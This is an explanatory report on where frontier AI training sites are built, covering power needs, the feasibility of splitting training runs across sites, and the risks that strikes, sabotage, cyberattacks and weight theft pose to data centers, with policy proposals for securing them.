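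In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five US sites to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 now have more than that in IT power alone. Abilene reached one gigawatt of total power around November 1, three to four months late. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta each have less than 700 MW of IT power and have probably not reached it yet. So delays are common even at the best-funded sites, but most appear to last months, and the multi-year delay forecast for New Mexico is unusual.

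### How much power a training run needs

Companies would not need such large sites if training runs had stopped growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. By 2025 the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW, according to EPRI's study with Epoch AI, which forecasts future demand from three trends:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

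The computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Each year, hardware should become 33% to 52% more efficient and training runs should last 10% to 20% longer. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, the power needed for a run would grow about 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) to 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10)). On this forecast, a single run will need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and, according to Epoch AI, 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

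The forecast does not account for whether anyone can supply that much power, or whether developers will keep finding larger runs worth the money. The 2030 figures are therefore closer to an estimate of demand than a prediction. For comparison, the largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts.

### Time to power in four places

| Place | Evidence on speed | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
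| United States | 3 to 7 years for a grid connection; 122 days for 140 MW with on-site turbines | Firm power, grid equipment, gas pipelines |
| Gulf (UAE) | About 19 months from the unveiling of Stargate UAE to its expected first stage | US chip approvals, regional war |
| Nordic countries | 42 MW in use in Norway since July 2025 | No gigawatt-scale case yet |
| China | Under three years from the start of work to 170 MW at Horinger | Chips |

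China has the least trouble with electricity. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, calls grid connection "a non-issue" there in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that by 2030 China's spare generating capacity will exceed three times the electricity demand of the world's data centers. Yet Huawei, which is short of chips, took longer to reach 170 MW at Horinger than xAI did to reach a similar size with its own turbines.

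The planned schedule for the Gulf is fast. The US and UAE presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. Epoch AI expects the first stage around December 2026, and its database lists a planned 5 gigawatts there by 2030. But in April Epoch AI's *AI energy use* warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

The Nordic evidence is much thinner. The site in Norway is a poor guide to how long a gigawatt connection would take, because its 42 MW connection is far easier to get. In 2025 the IEA noted that connection queues were already long in many key regions, and that several jurisdictions had paused new data centers while grid operators worked through a backlog.

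Some analysts worry that these differences will push the training of frontier models out of the United States. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing. IFP thinks that keeping frontier training in the country will require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, and doubts that the United States can build fast enough.

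Waits for grid connections have so far moved projects within the United States more than out of it. Several leading developers plan sites of 5 gigawatts or more in Texas, where permits for on-site gas plants are easier to get. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, and by April 2026 it had secured more than the 10 gigawatts of US capacity it had promised by 2029, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Little of that capacity was running, as Epoch AI counted only 0.3 gigawatts in operation at Stargate's US sites that month. But OpenAI says it is looking for more sites across the country, which suggests it does not expect to run out of American power.

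The US advantage could weaken by 2030. If current trends continue, US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by then. On-site gas plants would cover a little over half of that if 57 gigawatts of them are built, and the grid would have to supply the rest. Local opposition could slow both the gas plants and the expansion of grid supply. But moving abroad would not solve the problem for the largest training runs. The full 5 gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi would be less than a third of what a 16-gigawatt run needs, so a developer would have to split the run across several sites whether it built in the US or abroad.

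## Training one model across several sites

A single training run is the hardest kind of work to split between sites, because all the chips adjust the same set of weights and must keep their copies in sync. Splitting a run across distant sites linked by fiber is called decentralized training. If it works well, a developer that can't get 5 gigawatts in one county can look for 1 gigawatt in each of five, and an attack on one site is less likely to end the run.

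### What the sites exchange

The simplest way to split a training run is to divide the data. Each site keeps a full copy of the model. At every step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites, and the chips at each site calculate how to change every weight so that the model would better predict their share. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight. The sites exchange gradients, add them up and apply the same total, so their copies of the model stay identical.

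The size of the gradient depends on the size of the model. For a model with 10 trillion weights (also called parameters), at 2 bytes each, it is 20 terabytes, or 160 terabits. The time to exchange it has two parts:

exchange time ≈ gradient size ÷ bandwidth + fiber length ÷ speed of light in fiber

Sending 160 terabits in 10 seconds requires a bandwidth of 16 terabits per second. Distance adds little to the 10 seconds, because a signal travels through fiber at 200,000 km a second and crosses 4,800 km, more than the width of the United States, in 24 milliseconds.

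Developers can buy more bandwidth. With standard equipment, one pair of fibers carries about 51 terabits per second, so the example needs less than a third of one pair's capacity. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, the same exchange would take almost four and a half hours, and a large run may need more than a million exchanges. Developers can do little about the delay. It would matter more if they split the model itself between sites, because the chips would then have to swap partial results many times within each step.

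### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger case. It identifies 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and proposes a hypothetical data center near each one, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. (The subtitle mentions a dozen sites, but the calculations and list of plants use 23.) Together, the sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 100 days. This would take about 100 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

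The next step is to work out how often the sites must exchange gradients. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the gradient. Extrapolating from published research, Epoch AI put that limit at 1.1 billion tokens for this run:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

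To keep the slowdown under 5%, each exchange must take less than about a quarter of a second. The gradient is 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits), so the design gives each link 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA:

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 24 ms ≈ 0.22 seconds

The run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus. In practice the delay would be shorter, because sites can start sending part of the gradient while they calculate the rest.

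The network would also be cheap compared with the data centers it connects. Laying the fiber would cost $290 million, at about $60,000 per km, nearly all of it for digging. Switches would add $120 million, bringing the total to $410 million. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost to build, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

The batch size is the least certain number in the calculation, since the limit of 1.1 billion tokens is about 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. If the true limit were half as high, steps would take 2.4 seconds and the exchange would add 9%. Doubling the bandwidth would bring that back to 5% for roughly $150 million more, because the trench would already be dug.

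The power supply is a bigger weakness. These plants have unused capacity because the grid keeps them for the hours of highest demand. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates about 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch AI itself doubts that these particular plants would be available. Splitting a run means a developer doesn't have to ask one utility for 10 gigawatts, but it adds no firm supply to the grid. The data centers would have to cut their power use at peak times, although a split run could shift some work to sites where power was still plentiful.

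### Why developers build large campuses first

Even with such a cheap network, Epoch AI expects developers to build campuses of several gigawatts before they spread runs this widely. Long links can fail, and a run on many sites needs more complicated software to schedule work and save progress. Each site needs its own permits and workers, and fiber that crosses state lines needs more permits. A single campus can also run any training method, while a developer with scattered sites may not be able to use a better method if researchers discover one that needs constant heavy communication.

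Utilities, however, may prefer several smaller customers that they could replace to a single 5-gigawatt customer, whose bankruptcy could leave them with the lines and substations they built for it. Transmission also limits how much power one site can get, since even the highest-capacity US lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to spread training runs above 10 gigawatts over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. An earlier Epoch AI forecast put the largest training run possible in 2030 at 1 to 5 gigawatts on one campus and 2 to 45 gigawatts across several.

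Under current plans, developers should not have to split a training run across sites for a few years. By 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin should have enough power for a run of the size that EPRI's study forecasts for that year. The much larger runs forecast for 2030 would need more than one site.

### Synchronizing less often

A developer that lacks its own fiber network has to send less data. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this named DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". All sites start from the same weights, and each then trains alone for many steps on its own share of the text. The sites then compare results:

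shared update = average over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to adjust the starting weights, which then go to every site for the next round.

If the sites synchronize every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data. A 10-trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps would then need an average of 32 gigabits per second instead of 16 terabits. The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality at 500 steps, though on far smaller models. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times, so the link carries a steady flow and the chips can keep working. Together with a more compact number format, this cut the bandwidth needed about 100-fold.

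Training this way wastes computing, because the copies of the model diverge while the sites train alone, and averaging them recovers only part of what each one learned. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). By extrapolation, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing for the same result. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a company with eight 1-gigawatt sites would waste about $100 billion of computing. That is some 250 times the cost of the 4,800 km fiber network, so the company would do better to buy the fiber.

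Results from 2026 are more favorable to DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. On benchmarks, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. The sites no longer wait for one another, because a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.

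This also helps when hardware fails. In the accompanying technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88%. The method might therefore be worth using even within one campus. It can also combine older and newer chips, or use idle chips at distant sites.

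None of these tests is close to frontier scale. The largest model was about 800 times smaller than one with 10 trillion parameters. Nearly equal benchmark scores can also hide a real loss, because scores rise slowly as computing grows. The Google team reports that its method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, but the claim rests on models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Other researchers are still working on the original method's weaknesses. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the original method's synchronization as bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow or failed machines, and tests a remedy on models of up to a billion parameters.

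### Volunteers on the internet

Strangers can use the same methods to pool their computers over ordinary internet connections. Unlike a company linking its own campuses, these participants have few chips, often of different kinds, and may leave at any time. Home connections typically upload at around 60 megabits per second. If the participants synchronized at every step at that speed, training DeepSeek's V3 model would take 5,000 years.

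The table lists four of the largest models that groups have trained this way. The last column uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, by invitation, with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | By invitation | 2.9 × 10^23 |
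| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at a time, open to anyone, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, open to anyone, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 |

The run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) was the largest of this kind at the time. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold. The model beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven standard tests and trailed it by about 1 to 5 points on the others. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, but Meta trained it on nearly twice as much text.

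According to *Agora* (2026), Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days by splitting the model itself between machines, so a home computer had to hold only a few of its layers. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one data center.

These runs are still tiny compared with frontier runs. Covenant-72B used roughly 160 chips at a time (Abilene has about 400,000) and about a thousandth of Grok 4's total computation. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had been growing 5-fold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but neither of the 2026 runs in the table came close to a 20-fold jump.

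Epoch AI does not expect training runs over the internet to catch up with frontier runs this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have trained a model of about GPT-4's size in 100 days. The entire Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, enough for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site. Companies that can afford a frontier run have little reason to use the internet, since their own data centers are more efficient. Small runs over the internet matter more to regulators, because rules that depend on finding large data centers may miss them.

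### How far a developer can spread a run

Developers already train single models across neighboring buildings. Google did this for Gemini 2.5, according to Epoch AI. It has also been connecting campuses around Omaha. SemiAnalysis described three Google sites about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in *Multi Datacenter Training*, and expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The delay over 50 miles of fiber is less than half a millisecond.

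In the best public long-distance test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, at more than 96% of the speed it had measured at a single site. To keep that speed, it sent gradients in chunks while the chips kept calculating. The test used about 3,000 GPUs, less than 1% of Abilene's total.

Microsoft has built a network for training one model across several sites at full scale. Its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility, and reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the country in a year. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put Microsoft's fiber contracts at more than $10 billion, according to Transformer's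 *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That is about 25 times the cost of the 23-site network, although Microsoft's fiber also serves its other data centers.

Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks that join clusters in different regions.

It is less clear what Microsoft uses its link for. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But *Infinite scale* names no model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained on both sites at once, and it also describes the network as a way to send different kinds of work to different places.

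Some of that work is much easier to spread than the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. The chips that generate the attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few versions old, and they send back mostly text. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning project with more than 800 participating machines, generating attempts used four times as much computing as updating the weights. A company could therefore update the weights on one campus and generate attempts almost anywhere. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effects of this shift are still highly uncertain.

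A developer with its own fiber can probably spread a frontier run over a few campuses up to about 1,000 km apart today and lose only a few percent of its speed. A run across dozens of sites also looks feasible, but the public evidence for it is a calculation. Oceans between sites would not rule out a shared run either. The delay over 15,000 km of cable, enough to reach from Texas to Abu Dhabi, would be only 75 milliseconds, and a cable like MAREA could carry a 160-terabit gradient in under a second if it carried nothing else. But if the developer splits the run by data, every site holds a full copy of the weights, so each added site is another place where someone could steal them.

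## How location exposes a site to attack and theft

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating against the Gulf countries that host American forces. The drone strikes were probably the first time a military had deliberately attacked data centers from the air, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

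Amazon described the damage on its status page nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, according to The Stack. The strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some places water from fire suppression caused further damage. Power failures and water can disable computers in parts of a building that the drones did not hit. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption for the loss of its app, without naming AWS. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that the effects stayed mostly local, whereas software faults at AWS have caused outages around the world.

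Iran's Fars news agency wrote that the strike in Bahrain aimed to identify the site's role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed the strikes and accused Amazon of supporting the US military. The US military does run some work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and no outside party has established whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

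More attacks followed. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes one a day after the IRGC threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also describe an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. A ceasefire was in place by April 9, but in July the IRGC said it had hit Amazon in Bahrain again. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story, also reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data center.

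| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and damage a third in Bahrain | Amazon's own statement |
| Around April 1 | Strike on an AWS facility in Bahrain | Press report; Amazon declined to comment |
| About a month after the first strikes | Attack damages an Oracle site in Dubai | Vogt and Kollars |
| Late July | IRGC says it has destroyed the AWS site in Bahrain | Satellite images of extensive damage, some of it perhaps from earlier strikes; Amazon declined to comment |

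At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with one or more data centers, so that the others can take over if one fails. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover the data held only in one of its three UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in more than one zone. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised news "in the coming months". Nine months after the first strikes, that appears to be the latest public account of the sites.

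The zones were too close together to serve as backups for one another. AWS keeps them within 100 km of each other so that data can move between them quickly. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but not against an enemy that can reach the whole country. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that Amazon conceded the damage went beyond what its services could absorb. A backup in London or Frankfurt would have been safe, but the law requires some customers to keep their data in the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* suggests that governments may eventually have to change those laws.

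### The threat to Stargate UAE

On April 3, IRGC spokesman Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari published a video threatening Stargate UAE, the frontier campus that G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. The video showed satellite imagery of the site and the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* reports that Zolfaghari promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of US and Israeli facilities if the United States damaged Iran's power infrastructure.

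Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed. Iran has attacked the base during the war. The location had not been public, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. But secrecy gives little protection to a construction project this large, and Epoch AI's record of the work goes back to the clearing of land in June 2025.

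No chips were running at Stargate UAE when Iran made the threat. The first 200 MW are due this month, and G42 says work is on schedule. People familiar with the plans expect some changes to protect this first stage from air attack, and the rest of the 5 GW campus will probably be spread across the country.

### From cloud sites to frontier sites

The data centers that Iran struck were cloud facilities, which store data and run software for banks, shops and government departments, not frontier training sites. There is no public sign that anyone was developing a leading AI model in them. We therefore can't infer from the strikes how much damage a few drones would do to a campus with hundreds of thousands of liquid-cooled chips. But the strikes show that a government at war may attack a commercial data center on purpose, and that the site can stay out of action for much longer than the fighting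 lasts.

An outage of that length would be expensive at a frontier site. SynMax's estimate of cloud revenue was $3.5 million per megawatt each quarter. For the first stage of Stargate UAE, six months offline would cost:

200 MW × $3.5 million × 2 quarters = $1.4 billion

Repairs would come on top, to a stage that Epoch AI expects to cost $7.6 billion.

However, a developer could protect its work more easily than a bank could, because a training run can be delayed, while a bank's customers need their account records the same day. A training run periodically saves copies of its progress, and a developer that keeps those copies at another site can resume the run there. Replacing the chips would be harder, because very few other sites have hundreds of thousands of them, and those sites are busy.

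### Missiles and drones

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, is about 10,000 km from Iran, while Abu Dhabi is just across the Gulf. Iran was at war with the United States, but the data centers it hit were all in neighboring countries. Vogt and Kollars argue that sites inside the United States or China are somewhat protected from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. China and Russia have missiles that can reach Indiana, but a government that fired one would start a war with a nuclear power. An attacker might expect a milder response to a strike on an American company's building in a third country.

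Distance does not strengthen the building itself. The fences, guards and cameras at most data centers are meant to stop intruders. Much of the cooling and backup power equipment stands outdoors, so an attack can stop the computing without reaching the server halls. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that a data center is essentially a warehouse full of expensive equipment, and that there is little anyone can do to harden it against bombs and drones.

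Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is somewhat less pessimistic. It lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, jamming and air defenses as options, but warns that they are costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. These defenses also leave the power supply outside the fence exposed. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, told the Guardian that companies serious about building in the Middle East may need missile defense.

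A data center in the United States depends on the US military for air defense, while one in the Gulf depends on the host government and whatever help Washington decides to give. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of US data center security by the think tank American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI infrastructure abroad or who is liable if a war takes such a site offline.

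Analysts disagree about how much of the Gulf's exposure comes from geography. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), Muhammad Saad argues that political choices made the sites targets. Gulf states gave up Chinese technology in exchange for American chips, and Washington ran military operations on the same cloud that the region's banks used. On this view, a Gulf data center that did no American military work would be safer.

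Iran's own statements partly support Saad. NDTV quotes the IRGC's claim in July that the Bahrain site played a major role in supplying information to the American army. But w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports that the IRGC also described that attack as retaliation for US strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. The IRGC also threatened Stargate UAE before the site had done any computing. Iran seems to have valued these sites as targets partly because they were American property it could reach. A developer that refused military work would not remove that motive, and it would struggle to prove its refusal to an enemy. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that data centers don't carry a sticker showing whether they hold military data.

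The threats to data centers in the Gulf are also a poor guide to the threats in other foreign locations. In northern Europe, Vogt and Kollars worry mainly about Russian interference that stops short of open war. In Johor, the Malaysian state with the largest operating sites in Southeast Asia, they find it hard to imagine a direct Chinese attack. They think Beijing is more likely to use diplomatic pressure to cut American companies off from their computers there.

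### Sabotage by people on the ground

A data center that is hard to reach with missiles, such as one in Indiana, can still be sabotaged. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against outdoor equipment at US data centers, and that intelligence agencies have warned of more serious attacks. It expects US residents to carry out more physical attacks on domestic sites than foreign agents, although foreign states also sponsor sabotage and espionage. In a 2026 industry survey, 61% of respondents named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024.

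A site's location affects who might want to attack it. Data centers have become a bitter local issue in parts of the United States, and a tiny minority of opponents may turn to violence. The UAE tolerates very little public protest, which probably makes such attacks less likely there. Agents of a hostile neighbor are a greater threat to a Gulf site. No public data allow a real comparison, because even US operators have no general duty to report intrusions and rarely do.

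An insider with a valid badge is a danger anywhere. Building in Indiana doesn't guarantee vetted staff, because no federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centers. The government sets physical security rules for commercial clouds that host federal systems, but they don't cover most private sites. A site abroad could therefore have better-vetted staff than one in the United States if its owner or the host government required stricter vetting.

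The stakes are higher in the United States, though, because so much of the computing is there. The site in New Carlisle, Indiana, now has more computing capacity than all the foreign sites in Epoch AI's June data combined. If it stopped, most of its users, who for now are all Anthropic's, would lose access at once. An attack there could affect AI development more than one in the Gulf, even if it is much less likely.

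### Cyberattacks on power and cooling

Distance matters least for cyberattacks. In November 2023, hackers working for Iran's IRGC broke into the control system of a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the system by hand. This was more than two years before Iranian drones reached Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

China's efforts have been larger. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. CISA concluded that the group's aim was to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 victims. The hackers spent ten months inside the systems of one of them, a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

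None of these attacks on utilities is known to have stopped a data center, but they matter because frontier sites depend on outside power and water. A power cut may only pause a training run, but a cooling failure can damage the hardware. Most water systems near large US data center clusters belong to towns or rural cooperatives with few IT staff, according to the American Security Project. A developer with a multibillion-dollar campus may therefore depend on a utility that can't afford a security team.

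Location does determine which utility that is, and who helps when something goes wrong. In the United States, 16 sectors count as critical infrastructure, each with a federal agency responsible for its security, but data centers are not one of them. The agencies that oversee water and power cover the suppliers, but nobody is in charge of the connection between the suppliers and the data center. In the UAE, a developer would rely on Emirati authorities to protect the utilities and to share what they know about an attack.

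Companies can reduce their dependence on outside water and power wherever they build. Air-cooled chillers save water, and an on-site power plant reduces reliance on the grid. But the owner then has to secure the plant's control systems itself. An on-site plant also puts more of the equipment on one plot, which makes the site less vulnerable to a hacked utility but more vulnerable to drones where they can reach it.

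### Theft of models and chips

The weights of a frontier model are the most valuable thing to steal, because a rival could use them to run the model without training it. Because the developer would still have its own copy, it might never notice the theft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that drew on 21 security experts, warns that the data centers now being built are not on track to be secure against the most capable states.

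Some thefts would come through the network, and a company's home country is no protection against those because they can start from any country. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. When OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023, it judged that the attacker was acting alone and did not tell the authorities.

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. People can memorize an idea or pass it on in conversation, but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. For a model with 10 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each:

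copying time = size of weights ÷ outgoing bandwidth

20 terabytes ÷ 100 megabits per second ≈ 18.5 days

A site that limited all its outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second would give its security team more than two weeks to notice the file being copied out. This works best at an isolated training site. Decentralized training needs fast links between campuses, and the 16-terabit-a-second link from the earlier example could carry the same file in 10 seconds. A developer that spreads a run over several campuses therefore has to guard every link and both ends of it, whether the campuses are in Ohio or Abu Dhabi.

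Location matters more when the thief has help on site, or when a government can demand access. Host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. According to Brookings, even close allies have laws and intelligence services that don't always serve American interests. An American developer is subject to US law wherever it builds, and in the Gulf it also has to deal with the host government.

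Keeping training at home doesn't remove this risk. A data center needs a model's weights to answer requests, so if OpenAI serves its best models from Abu Dhabi, their weights will be there even if it trained them in Texas. Brookings concludes that the useful question is which kinds of work and assets can go to which countries, and on what conditions. A developer could keep its newest model in the United States and run older ones abroad, but foreign users would then get a slower or weaker service.

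Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky, and American companies buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and cooling equipment there. This risk is about the same in Indiana and the Gulf, because the same suppliers serve both.

Chips are the other target. A single Nvidia H100 or H200 is small enough to smuggle, as Brookings notes, while a much larger processor such as the Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. The newest Nvidia systems come in racks that weigh more than a ton, so they are probably hard to steal too. The amount of smuggling into China shows that demand there is strong. A thief in Indiana would still have to get the chips past US export controls, but chips in Malaysia or the Gulf are already outside the United States, so the US government depends on local police and customs officers to stop smuggling.

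### Spying by neighbors in a shared building

Many companies rent space in a data center with other tenants, which is called colocation. Each tenant has its own racks but shares the power, cooling and network connections. According to Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They warn that an American company could be training an advanced model inches from a Chinese tenant, which Chinese law could require to help Beijing's intelligence services.

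The neighbor and contractors who swap servers might have legitimate access to the building, and either could plant a listening device or replace a component. IAPS warns that attackers can sometimes infer secrets from the electrical and electromagnetic signals that hardware gives off. It thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and outside researchers find that hard to check because manufacturers keep the designs private. Neither study documents a case in which a neighbor stole a frontier model this way.

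Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier overseas, where US regulators have no authority. In the United States, the government can review foreign investments and block equipment from hostile countries. In 2024, it closed a Chinese-owned site in Wyoming because the site was close to nuclear missiles and officials feared spying. The government has fewer powers abroad, and landlords there rarely tell tenants who else is in the building. Hardly any space is vacant in Southeast Asia, so companies take whatever they can get. Both American and Chinese companies are investing heavily in Johor.

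However, the risk is easy to overstate for frontier sites. Of the computing that Epoch AI had observed at the largest AI sites by June, 93% was in the United States, although Shah and Feldman write that most data center construction is happening overseas. Many of those sites also have a single user, as New Carlisle does with Anthropic, and a developer that fills a whole building faces no risk from other tenants.

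Companies do share large American sites, however. Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and Cursor, and Lake Mariner with G42. There is no evidence that any of these companies spies on the others. But a developer can't tell who its neighbors are just from knowing that a site is in the United States. In both countries, it would have to ask the landlord or settle the question in its lease.

### Proposals for securing sites

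The US government has considered several rules that would have covered some of these risks, and has put few of them into effect.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers must verify who uses their servers to train AI models (proposed 2024) | Effectively dead |
| Limits on where companies store model weights, and required safeguards (January 2025) | Effectively dead |
| Restrictions on Chinese equipment in US data centers | Shelved in early 2026 |
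| High-security data center standards for military and intelligence use (called for in July 2025) | Not issued by June 2026 |
| Data centers as the 17th critical infrastructure sector | Proposed by the American Security Project, June 2026 |

Shah and Feldman say that the Trump administration dropped the equipment restrictions to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. They want basic standards for building access, staff screening and hardware inspection, and they urge companies with frontier models to find out who their neighbors are. The American Security Project would put CISA in charge of data centers, require operators to report incidents, and have the water, energy and communications agencies plan together.

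No security standard exists specifically for AI data centers, and IAPS proposes creating one. The first version would collect current best practice, and later versions would aim to stop attacks by the most capable states. Governments could write the standard into their purchasing contracts and export licenses, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are. IAPS also wants publicly funded research on protecting chips and weights, a system for sharing news of attacks and near misses, and a shift away from Chinese components. Insurers may end up enforcing some of these measures. CNN reports that data center insurance is becoming much more expensive and that some insurers won't cover certain risks.

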